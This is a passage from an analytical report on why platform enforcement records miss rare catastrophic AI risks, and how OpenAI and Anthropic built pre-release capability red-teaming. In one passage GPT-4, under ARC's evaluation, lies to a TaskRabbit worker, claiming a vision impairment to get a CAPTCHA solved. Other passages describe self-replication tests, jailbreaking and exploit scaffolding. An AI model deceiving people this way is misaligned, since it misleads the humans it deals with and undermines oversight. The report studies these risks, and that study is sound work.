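Mossel and Ohannessian show that the missing mass can still be learned for some families of distribution, if we add the right assumptions about how the world works, which the data do not contain. A threat model is a much looser assumption, but it plays a similar role. It adds knowledge of how an attack would happen, which comes from chemistry or computer security rather than from the log.

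### Frequent small losses and one enormous loss

In a second invented example, a service has two problems. One is a kind of abuse that happens 10,000 times a year and does 1 unit of damage each time. The other is a disaster that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year and would do a billion units of damage.

The common abuse causes 10,000 units of harm a year. The disaster would cause a billion units and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so its expected harm is 100,000 units a year, ten times as much. After ten years, the enforcement record will contain about 100,000 cases of the common abuse, and the chance that it contains no disasters is 0.9999^10, or 99.9%. A manager who assigned staff by number of cases would assign everyone to the common abuse, even though it is the smaller problem.

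Ten quiet years are also very weak evidence that the disaster is unlikely. At the same 95% standard, they rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 quiet years. If the true chance were ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm would be a million units a year, yet there would still be a 99% chance of seeing no disaster in ten years.

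The example shows only that a blank record cannot settle the argument, because we would expect one whether the danger is negligible or very large. I chose the 1-in-10,000 figure, and nobody has a record to check it against. A smaller number would have made the disaster look trivial. People can also invent terrifying rare events without limit, and a company that took all of them seriously would never release anything.

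### The next model

Even a complete record of every conversation anyone has had with today's model, with every label correct, would not show what the next model can do.

Misuse requires a person who wants to cause harm and a model able to help. If the model lacks the ability, no attack succeeds, however many people try. No model had been able to break into Zero Energy, the simulated company network, until Astra did. OpenAI could not have predicted this from even a complete record of how people had used the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The record might have shown how many users wanted to break into networks, which is useful for a threat model but does not indicate what a new model can do.

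Even a single model's abilities can change after its release. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time at exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and a way of working. It succeeded 71% of the time on its first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

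Barnett and Thiergart use this example to argue that capability tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. They also argue that testing today's model does not reliably predict what the next one will do. Both criticisms apply to enforcement records as well, since users without the better scaffolding would have left no trace of what GPT-4 Turbo could do with it. Tests have the advantage that they can be run as soon as a new model exists, whereas an enforcement record begins only after the company has let people use the model.

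### Why a quiet record is persuasive

Organisations tend to trust records without incidents anyway. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argue that learning from experience makes organisations overlook the long run, the larger picture and their own potential failures. "Experience rarely generates a rare event," they write. People who work in nuclear safety are therefore likely to overestimate how well they prevent disasters, because each year without an accident seems to confirm that their methods work.

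Success makes this worse, because an organisation gets quick, clear feedback when it improves something it already does and slow, uncertain feedback when it explores something new. It therefore does more of the familiar work, becomes better at it, and finds new work even less attractive. A team can show its managers a graph of the prevalence of hate speech falling by half, but it can't show them that a year spent studying a weapon nobody has built prevented anything.

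Levinthal and March also note that when junior staff cope well with a problem, their superiors feel less pressure to change the system. The moderators who kept deleting copies of Islamic State execution videos were coping in this way.

Individuals have a similar bias. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) discusses experiments in which people who learned from repeated choices gave too little weight to rare events. One explanation is that people rely on a handful of past cases. If someone relies on five cases, there is about a 95% chance that none of them includes a 1-in-100 event. Researchers disagree about whether relying on so few cases is the main cause of the bias.

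This evidence is by analogy, since neither work studied content moderators. Levinthal and March's remark about nuclear safety is also a theoretical argument about how experience affects people, and they did not measure anyone's confidence. Still, the conditions they describe closely match those of a trust-and-safety team, which has much experience with common abuse but almost none with catastrophe.

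*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn when "history is not generous with experience". According to *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Global CEO's magazine summary of the paper, some organisations have a little history to learn from, and others have none and so create some. One way to create it is to run a dangerous capability evaluation such as Zero Energy. March and colleagues warn that such methods do not guarantee valid knowledge. Lessons from an undefended imitation network, for example, may not apply to a real company.

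Organisations can also learn from near misses. Nuclear plants, airlines and armed forces study them as early warnings, according to *Categorizing errors in high-reliability organizations*, and scholars advise these organisations to look ahead as well as back. The refused requests and banned accounts in an AI company's enforcement record are similar to near misses. They are worth studying, but they are harder to interpret than a near collision between two aircraft. The aircraft could certainly have crashed, whereas a model that refused a request may or may not have been able to help with it. Anthropic's biology tests made that difference visible.

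### Acting before the evidence arrives

Levinthal and March write, "By the time knowledge is needed, it is too late to gain it." They add that an organisation can't easily tell beforehand what knowledge it will need. AI companies face the same problem when they decide how to prepare for a severe harm.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the first International AI Safety Report. For most risks, the paper favors an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which a company releases a technology in stages, monitors it, collects incident reports, and tightens its precautions once it can see what goes wrong. Trust and safety works in a very similar way. The paper defends this strategy on the grounds that premature rules often do more harm than good, and gives the example of airline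 deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

Shah and colleagues reject waiting to observe a harm before addressing it when the harm could damage humanity as a whole, because even the first occurrence would be unacceptable. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation, since a test that proved them right would have killed everyone. But precautions based on little evidence are more likely to be mistaken, and researchers may spend years on a problem that never arises or a solution that doesn't work. Shah and colleagues accept this risk for severe harms and try to limit it. They prepare for dangers that could come from capabilities they can foresee, and postpone work on more speculative ones until there is better evidence.

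The compromise depends on AI improving without large, sudden jumps, so that people can foresee a postponed danger before it arrives. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can count on this. Evaluators hope to see a weaker version of a dangerous ability before the stronger one, but both might appear in the same model, or so close together that nobody runs a test in between. The Zero Energy results look like a jump, but they don't settle the disagreement, because a pass-or-fail test can hide steady progress.

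The dilemma is also a reason not to dismiss enforcement. If Shah and colleagues are right, waiting for evidence is sensible for most of what an AI company has to deal with, and a trust-and-safety team is well equipped to do it. But someone has to decide which harms are too severe to handle this way before any of them has happened. Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold to society. They also say that their approach to misuse should work for future capabilities only if threat modelling identifies the risks in time. Doing that requires people who can work out how an attack might succeed without having seen one.

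## Have platform safety teams ever acted before a harm occurred?

In August 2020, more than two months before the American presidential election, Facebook's employees were planning in case President Trump used the platform to dispute the result. Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Braces Itself for Trump to Cast Doubt on Election Results*, reported that the company had mapped out almost 80 scenarios and invited people from government, think tanks and universities to rehearse some of them. Stamos, by then at Stanford, told the reporters that the United States had never had a president whom platforms might have to treat as a "bad actor".

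Facebook's preparation is probably the best evidence that calling trust and safety reactive is unfair. Its staff reasoned about a harm that had not happened, held exercises and prepared countermeasures. Guy Rosen described part of the work as "red teaming".

Claims of this kind need checking, though, because what the industry calls "proactive" work is often just removing content before a user complains. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on workshops held in 2022 with 33 moderation professionals, most of whom wanted more preventive work. Joseph Seering, a researcher at Stanford, told Blackwell that he would rather use "proactive" for something like preventive medicine.

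What a team is trying to foresee also matters. Knowing how abusers behave helps a great deal in foreseeing a new abuse of an existing feature, such as a way to disrupt an election through Facebook groups. To discover that an existing AI model can do something harmful that no user has yet asked of it, someone has to experiment on the model. Predicting what a model that hasn't been built yet will be able to do requires studying how models improve.

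### A rule against videos that were still rare

On 6 January 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove some deepfakes, which are videos made or altered with AI to look authentic. The rule covered those that would mislead an average person into believing that someone had said words they never said. Two days later, Monika Bickert, who ran the company's content policy, explained the rule to a congressional subcommittee and said deepfakes were "still relatively rare on the internet" but would become a significant challenge as more people used them (Bickert, 2020, *Testimony of Monika Bickert*).

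Facebook consulted more than 50 experts. It also paid people to help make a new collection of videos, because real examples of deepfakes were scarce, and offered the collection to researchers in a public contest to build deepfake detectors.

The staff had earlier cases to draw on. People had been making face-swapped pornography since 2017, and in 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, edited so that she seemed to slur her words, spread widely on Facebook. According to BNN Bloomberg (2020), the company later said it had moved too slowly to limit that video's reach. Newcomb (2020), in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off 'Cat and Mouse' Game*, also saw the rule as an attempt to show regulators that Facebook was acting before the election.

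The new rule would not have caught the Pelosi video, because its maker had used ordinary editing software. Critics noticed this immediately. An article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook's new policy on misleading information excludes content posted by politician* (2020) pointed out that simple tools had produced most of the damaging fakes of recent years.

The gap caused trouble three years later. In May 2023 a user posted a seven-second clip of President Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, looped so that he appeared to be touching her inappropriately. The rule didn't cover the clip because it was made without AI and showed him doing something rather than saying something. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the post could stay up but called the rule "incoherent". In *Altered Video of President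 Biden* (2024), the Board objected that Meta had defined the offence by how a video was made instead of specifying the harms it wanted to prevent. It asked Meta to cover audio, and actions as well as speech.

Meta accepted much of this. Its *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* explained that the company had written the rule when realistic AI content was rare and people were mainly worried about video.

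The 2020 rule counts as anticipatory, since Facebook expected a rare kind of deception to become common and prepared for it. But the staff predicted a new political use for existing software, and they guessed wrong about the form it would take. Bickert described a contest to improve detectors, but no attempt to find out what the next generation of video software would be able to do.

### A contested election

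Facebook's planning for the 2020 election started from its experience in 2016, when Russian operatives used the platform to inflame American voters. Many of the scenarios it planned for therefore concerned the weeks before the vote, such as hackers leaking documents or a foreign state discouraging people from going to the polls. Isaac and Frenkel's sources said that in the summer of 2020 the company focused more on the period after the vote, and that this work sped up when Trump began attacking postal ballots in August.

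The exercises changed what Facebook did. One participant said the idea of labelling posts from state-controlled media came up in a session and that Facebook introduced the labels in June. Rosen (2021) wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company thought a contested result highly likely and "planned specifically for that scenario".

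Facebook also prepared emergency controls, which employees called "break the glass" measures. It could show users fewer posts that its software predicted might incite violence, and delete posts even when the software was less certain than usual that they broke a rule. It could also stop recommending political groups and limit how many people a group's members could invite each day.

There is some evidence that these controls worked. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion posts that American adults shared between July 2020 and February 2021. Among posts reshared at least 100 times and rated false by fact-checkers, daily views fell from about 50 million in early July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the election, declined again during November, and rose in December after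 Facebook withdrew many of the measures.

The timing suggests that the measures caused the fall but does not prove it. Views were already declining before 9 October, the date the researchers give for the start of the most intensive period. The team's academic members asked Meta for more details of what it had done but did not get them. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that Facebook had "pressed many buttons" and that nobody could say which one mattered, although he doubted that misinformation would have dropped to nearly zero without them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* supports his general point with evidence that the emergency changes to the news feed reduced the misinformation users saw.

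Facebook did much worse with groups. Hours after the polls closed, Trump's supporters began gathering under the slogan "Stop the Steal". By the time Facebook banned the first such group, on 5 November, it had more than 360,000 members. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), which draws on internal documents, describes how supporters moved to other groups. Facebook cut the limit on invitations from 100 a day to 30, but the groups kept growing. 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations, and the company's researchers had warned about such "mass inviters" in August.

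Both findings can be true. Facebook seems to have slowed the spread of individual posts that fact-checkers had rated false, while the Stop the Steal movement grew through invitations. The company had correctly predicted that Trump might dispute the result, but it had built its policies after 2016 to catch fake accounts, such as Russian trolls posing as Americans. Stop the Steal consisted of real people using their own names, a problem that an internal report called "coordinated authentic harm". Fortune (2021) quotes the report's conclusion that the company's early attention to individual violations "made us miss the harm in the broader network".

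People disagree about whether Facebook also relaxed too soon. According to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the company rolled back as many as 22 measures after the election. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who disclosed the documents, said it did so "to prioritize growth over safety". Rosen replied that many measures had stayed in place until the inauguration and that it was absurd to blame Facebook's handling of one part of its plan for the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

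The documents also support Allen's complaint that employees often see a problem long before their company acts. In 2019 a Facebook researcher created an account for a fictional user, Carol Smith, a conservative mother from the South, and had it follow mainstream conservative news and humour. Within a week, Facebook was recommending a page that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. This is perhaps the closest thing to a dangerous capability evaluation in the record before generative AI, because the researcher tested the system directly instead of waiting for a complaint. But Facebook was presumably already making similar recommendations to real people like Carol.

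### Learning to design for safety

Advocates of "safety by design" want companies to anticipate harms before they launch a product. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began promoting the idea in 2018. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) argues that the shift from reacting to harms to preventing them is one of the most important changes in the history of trust and safety, and that AI companies should make the same shift.

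Antonina Vykhrest worked on safety at TikTok and later directed trust and safety at the games company Rockstar. By her account, platforms went from crisis to crisis in the 2010s, including Russian election interference and incitement to violence in Myanmar, and eventually learned that adding protections after launch costs far more and works less well. She recommends that teams ask at the idea stage what could go wrong, who would be vulnerable and what the worst case would be. She says they should then write safety requirements into the product's specification, such as requiring a user's approval before the system takes certain actions, and assess the product's effects before and after launch.

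Her other lessons are to include experts on society as well as engineers in safety teams, publish test results including failures, prepare for unintended consequences, and involve the people a product might hurt. She thinks AI companies could quickly learn what took platforms two decades to learn.

Her procedure could turn up a harm that nobody has seen, because it asks for the worst case, which is how a threat model begins. But she does not describe a platform that used it to find a new harm before launch, and her main examples are companies that failed to look ahead. She also writes that the most devastating consequences are usually unanticipated, and that what matters is how quickly a company detects and responds to them. This view is close to the "observe and mitigate" strategy that Shah and colleagues consider too risky for the most severe harms.

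The practitioners in Blackwell's workshops doubted that companies had changed as much as Vykhrest suggests. Matthew Katsaros, who had done research at Twitter and Facebook, said most moderation happens "far too late" and companies rarely prioritize earlier work. Blackwell recruited mainly through people she knew. Her workshops also took place three years before Vykhrest wrote, so practice may have improved since.

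A measure that prevents harm may still be a response to earlier harm. One of Blackwell's participants praised a Twitter prompt that asked users whether they really wanted to send a message. The prompt could stop an insult before it reached anyone, but Twitter knew to add it because people had been insulting each other there for years.

The child-safety commitments of 2024 came closer to testing what a model can do. In April 2024, Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on technology and society, announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several smaller companies had accepted safety-by-design principles for generative AI. The companies promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data and to test during development whether their models could produce it.

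A model trained without any images of abuse may still be able to produce them by combining what it learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography. In one of their promises, the companies agreed to address this risk when choosing training data for image, video and audio models. Child-safety specialists had inferred the risk from how models learn, and they asked developers to act before release.

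They already knew the answer for some models, however. People had been using open-source image generators to make this material since at least 2023, and that abuse prompted the commitments. A company that tests a new model for the same ability before release is acting before that model can be misused, but the principles address a kind of harm that was already known.

### After Christchurch

The system that platforms built after the Christchurch attack was openly a response to it. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. The company removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Users had altered many of them slightly to get past its matching software.

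Large platforms had already founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017 to share digital signatures of terrorist material. Vykhrest thinks even this was late, since the Islamic State had been posting propaganda for years. After Christchurch, the forum's members agreed on an emergency protocol. When an attacker's own video is spreading, the forum declares an incident and members quickly share signatures of the video and its variants, so that other platforms can block copies as users upload them. They first used the protocol in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

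The protocol prevents some of the harm from each new attack. It also shows that a team can prepare carefully for a future event when it closely resembles a past one. Learning from past attacks is sensible for viral video, because a platform can do better next time, but it would be a poor way to learn about a model that could help somebody start a pandemic.

### When the law requires foresight

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including "foreseeable" harm to fundamental rights and elections. They must do this every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they identify.

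On paper, the Digital Services Act's risk assessment requirements are more demanding than anything Facebook did voluntarily in 2020. The first reports appeared in late November 2024 (Albert, 2024, *DSA risk assessment reports*). *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute brief on that first round, found that companies had largely failed to consider how the design of their own platforms contributed to risk. The companies were also vague about the data and methods they had used to judge whether their precautions worked.

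Later rounds of assessments were not much better. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) examined three years of assessments, each more than 100 pages long. It found that those from the second and third years were better organised and easier to read, but that their content had not meaningfully improved. The civil-rights group Liberties compared two rounds and found "no meaningful evolution" in how companies described and addressed threats to elections. Liberties and EPD, a democracy organisation, used benchmarks that included whether a company treated a risk as a product of its own service's structure or only as misuse by others.

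These reviewers are campaigners and researchers who want companies to disclose more, and they can see only the published versions of the assessments. Albert noted that redactions had already raised questions. A company may have a more thorough assessment that it keeps private for fear of lawsuits or of giving ideas to abusers.

The regulators' summary also concentrated on familiar problems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* lists mental health, the protection of minors and the effects of generative AI on platforms among the main findings. One precaution it mentions is software that recognises emojis used as code for illegal drugs. According to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the summary's discussion of AI centred on recommender systems, which had been choosing what appeared in people's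 feeds for years.

The Act shows that a government can require a company to write about foreseeable harm and still get little foresight. It also deals with the risks a particular service poses to its users and to society. A team that answered every question well would learn a lot about how people might abuse the service's features, but might have no reason to ask what a more powerful model could do.

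### What 43 experts expected from generative AI

For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) asked 43 trust-and-safety specialists from companies, universities and civil society about the future. They held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants described memorable experiences with generative AI and heard a short talk about how it works. They then wrote down important changes they expected within one or two years, discussed what attackers might do, and wrote optimistic stories set two years ahead.

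Experts in all five fields thought the technology would help both attackers and defenders. Attackers could work faster, write persuasively in languages they didn't speak, and need much less skill. A romance scammer who once messaged a few victims by hand could oversee chatbots messaging many. Defenders hoped to use AI to find abuse, speed up investigations and spare moderators from seeing the worst images.

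The child-safety group feared that newly generated images would overwhelm a system built to match known ones. The scams group expected the arms race to continue with better tools on both sides. The elections group thought the effect might be modest because false information was already plentiful.

Much of this was about abuse already under way, or about old abuse becoming easier. But a few participants had tested what existing models could do, whether or not anyone had yet misused them. One child-safety expert described imagining what an abuser would want and then seeing the model produce it. An expert on violent extremism reported using jailbreaks to get answers on propaganda, bomb-making and CBRN weapons. The extremism expert did not say whether the answers were correct or any better than a search engine's, so the remark is not evidence for or against uplift.

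Some people also made predictions about technology that did not exist yet. One person in the same group expected a model that would make 3D-printed weapons easy to produce, and called this "inevitable". A child-safety expert worried that a new type of image generator would make all current detection tools obsolete. Neither proposed a way to tell when such a model had arrived.

Other participants thought their field already spent too much time on the future. One in the extremism group said that discussions of AI focused too much on speculation while present harm was "very apparent". One in the hate and harassment group complained that money was going into building artificial general intelligence instead of solving today's problems. Child-safety workers said that reports were sometimes increasing by a couple of hundred per cent a year while their resources stayed flat, which is a good reason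 not to study weapons that nobody has used.

The sample is small, with one group for each field, and four of the five authors worked at Google, which hosted the workshops in its offices. The organisers also asked participants to imagine the future, which their employers may never do. The study is therefore good evidence that trust-and-safety experts can think ahead when given a day for it, but weaker evidence that they do so at work.

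Taken with the earlier cases, it suggests that platform teams are quite good at foreseeing new abuses of familiar features, though they often get the details wrong or lack the authority to act. They have searched existing models for unused abilities less often, and mostly in recent years. The clearest examples concern child abuse, a harm they knew well. The record contains a few predictions about models not yet built, but no method for testing those predictions. The workshops began a year after the release of GPT-4, which red teamers had already tested for dangerous abilities. The experts may have picked up the idea from AI companies, so we can't tell from their answers whether platform teams would have started testing capabilities on their own.

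## Who built capability testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, and what did trust and safety contribute?

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training and about seven months before its release. The model had no customers yet, so there was no misuse to study. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes what the experts found, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the staff who organised the tests, built the product and policed its use.

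### Testing GPT-4 before release

More than 50 experts took part, mainly from thirteen fields that included biological risk, nuclear risk, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, healthcare and "industry trust and safety". OpenAI chose the areas partly because of risks already observed in language models and partly because users were showing more interest in some subjects, so even this exercise was partly reactive. The company acknowledged that its recruiting probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

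Some of the tests resembled the work of platform moderators. OpenAI wrote prompts to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and other content its policy prohibited, then used classifiers and human reviewers to measure how often the model produced it.

The weapons tests compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and did not depend on a policy. Red teamers put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to both. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the model would be most useful to people without scientific training, because it could find obscure public information and explain it simply. But many of its answers were too vague to use, longer ones contained more mistakes, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

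This was an early measurement of uplift because it compared the model with tools people already had. But the testers chose the questions themselves, so the result shows how quickly someone who knew what to ask could find answers. They did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 this way.

One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database and a program that checked whether a supplier sold a given compound. The tester asked for substitutes for a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found some for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, perhaps by mistake or because the supplier knew the tester worked at a university. The drug was harmless, but someone could have used the same steps to find substitutes for a dangerous compound.

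The cybersecurity results were less worrying. Outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that used them. It was better at writing phishing emails, provided it had background on the target.

OpenAI used the experts' findings to train the released version to refuse more requests, including requests for help making dangerous chemicals. It also trained classifiers to detect the new risks the experts had identified, and added them to the enforcement system that monitored customers.

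### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself onto new computers and acquire resources without human help. This risk was less familiar, and OpenAI called it speculative.

ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program could earn more money and set up more copies of itself if it ran on a cloud computing service with a little money and a language model account. ARC also gave GPT-4 separate tasks, such as phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

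In the best-known task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and the model wrote that it should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

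ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. But it never had the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. It also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the released version and fine-tune it before anyone could judge it reliably.

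### Who did the work

The *Technical Report* credits Lama Ahmad with leading the expert red-teaming programme and Sarah Shoker with the red teaming on national security and weapons proliferation. Ahmad was on OpenAI's Policy Research team, according to the biography published with Ahmad's talk *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024). The report lists Dave Willner separately, under "Deployment", as trust and safety lead. His colleagues there worked on usage policy, engineering, and "monitoring and response".

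This suggests that policy researchers organised the capability tests while trust and safety prepared to look after the released product. But the same credits show that the division was not complete. OpenAI lists nine people under trust-and-safety monitoring and response, and six of them also seem to be on its list of internal adversarial testers (two under shortened names), which means they helped attack the model before its release. Willner is among the many contributors to the system card. The credits do not show whether the six were trying to extract hate speech or weapons advice, so they may have tested only whether the model would follow the rules.

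OpenAI continued to use both kinds of test. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that some campaigns look for violations of a known policy and others explore areas that no policy clearly covers. For o1, a later family of models, outside testers tried jailbreaks and requests to plan real attacks, and examined the models' ability to do AI research.

### Madry's three teams

In late 2023 OpenAI created a separate team, Preparedness, to study catastrophic misuse, led by Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist from academia. In a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), Madry described safety at the company as a spectrum. At one end, the Safety Systems team dealt with abuse of OpenAI's own products. At the other, the Superalignment team focused on AI systems that might harm people of their own accord. Preparedness worked between them, studying how the harm that bad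 actors can do with AI changes over time and how to contain it.

Safety Systems and Preparedness both dealt with malicious people, so their work was hard to separate. They differed mainly in outlook, since Preparedness was to measure current risks, forecast how they would develop, and arrange protections in advance. Madry was also interested in AI progress at companies other than OpenAI.

Madry gave two reasons for not waiting until a model surprised its makers. First, the harm could already be happening by the time they found that "this model is actually doing some very bad stuff". Second, more people would want to steal a model that turned out to have a dangerous ability, so the company would need strong security already in place. Enforcement is especially limited against theft, because the bans a company uses against people who ask for help with a weapon don't stop someone running a stolen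 copy on their own computers.

Mądry said elaborate scenarios were useful for widening the range of risks under study, but he did not want the team to rely on frightening stories. It had to be able to establish whether a risk was real, and it needed especially good grounds for calling one not yet real. Three days earlier, in a written *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) for a US Senate forum, he had named the four areas the team would study first: personalised persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, and models acting autonomously. A separate project would look for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had yet thought to track.

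Madry thought that people "sitting in the room and thinking deeply" would never identify some of the unknown risks. He expected OpenAI to discover them only by releasing models carefully and seeing what the public did, which the company calls iterative deployment. In his Senate statement, he credited much of OpenAI's understanding of safety to learning from "observed risk and misuse". So Madry, the head of the forecasting team, expected to learn from the kind of evidence that enforcement produces, though he considered it insufficient.

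The new team also lacked established methods. Madry told his audience that the field did not have much science yet. When someone objected that a planned safety advisory group would include only OpenAI employees, he agreed that groupthink was a danger and said the company would also take outside advice.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers and biologists

Anthropic's early red teaming relied on members of the public. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say offensive or harmful things. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts.

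The researchers worried that this might upset the crowdworkers, so they read the trust-and-safety literature and interviewed people in the industry. Based on what they learned, they warned participants about the content they might see and let them choose topics they could tolerate. In surveys and informal comments, participants said they had enjoyed the task. Ganguli and colleagues described drawing on the industry's years of experience with people who look at disturbing material for a living, but they mention no advice from it on which dangers to test for.

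Unlike the platforms, which wrote detailed definitions, Anthropic left "harmful" undefined and asked participants which of two answers was worse. Facebook's moderators had worked in a similar way before Willner wrote his rulebook, but Anthropic wanted the comparisons in order to train models and did not have to justify a decision to a user.

The researchers also asked the crowdworkers to rate how actionable the answers were, but they saw no clear signal in the ratings and did not report them. Crowdworkers can recognise an insult, but they probably cannot tell whether advice on growing bacteria would work.

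*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that Anthropic, in its next project, spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who tested whether its model could supply information useful for designing or acquiring biological weapons.

The experts began with threat models. They worked out which information was dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. A single alarming answer might be useless to an attacker, who would often need many correct pieces of information in sequence. Counting rule-breaking answers would not show this, because ten unrelated fragments would score the same as ten consecutive steps.

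The experts then learned to question and jailbreak the model through a special secure interface. Anthropic had left out the trust-and-safety tools that monitored the public version and enforced its rules, because they would have interfered with measuring the model's abilities.

The model could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. It did so infrequently in most, but not all, of the areas the experts studied, and there were signs that larger models were more capable. Anthropic thought the added danger was probably small in 2023 but growing fairly quickly. It warned that, without protections, such risks might become real within two to three years.

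The details were too sensitive to publish, so outsiders could not check this judgement. The project had also not established how much the model added to existing tools. Anthropic listed a comparison with search engines as an important future experiment, although OpenAI's testers had already made a rough comparison.

The project also produced changes to training that reduced harmful answers, and classifier-based filters that made it harder to obtain the long chains of expert information an attacker would need. Anthropic applied both to its public model. The capability testers had found a reason for enforcement and also helped to design it.

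A former British government official on Anthropic's technical staff led its frontier-threats red teaming and was starting a new research team. Anthropic later listed six teams that drove its research on AI risks (Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety), but said that specialists outside all six were leading some core work, and gave this project as an example. The project was therefore not simply a product of trust and safety or of alignment research. Its approach owed a great deal to national security, where officials are used to asking what an enemy might be able to do.

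### Policy vulnerability testing

Anthropic's trust-and-safety staff had their own form of expert red teaming by 2024. Lazzaro (2024), in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*, reported on an overview in which the company listed tests for trust-and-safety risks separately from tests for national security risks. According to Blockchain News, which reposted the company's text, Anthropic called the trust-and-safety method "Policy Vulnerability Testing".

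Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how staff and outside experts identify an area of concern, then give Claude, the company's model, difficult prompts and compare its answers with company policies. The outside experts have included specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health. Before the 2024 American election, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, helped Anthropic find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic responded by adding a banner that directed users to an up-to-date source.

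In both the biology project and the election project, outside experts looked for problems before many users had encountered them. Trust and safety therefore had a suitable technique for studying an unreleased model, but used it to test whether Claude's answers and Anthropic's rules were good enough on subjects that had worried platforms for years. The biologists investigated whether the model made a catastrophe easier to cause, which they could do even if no rule covered it.

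### What OpenAI tracked after 2025

Of Madry's four original areas, persuasion was closest to the platforms' experience. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracked most closely. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead handle it by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse, including influence operations.

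The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets five criteria for a tracked category of risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as tracked categories.

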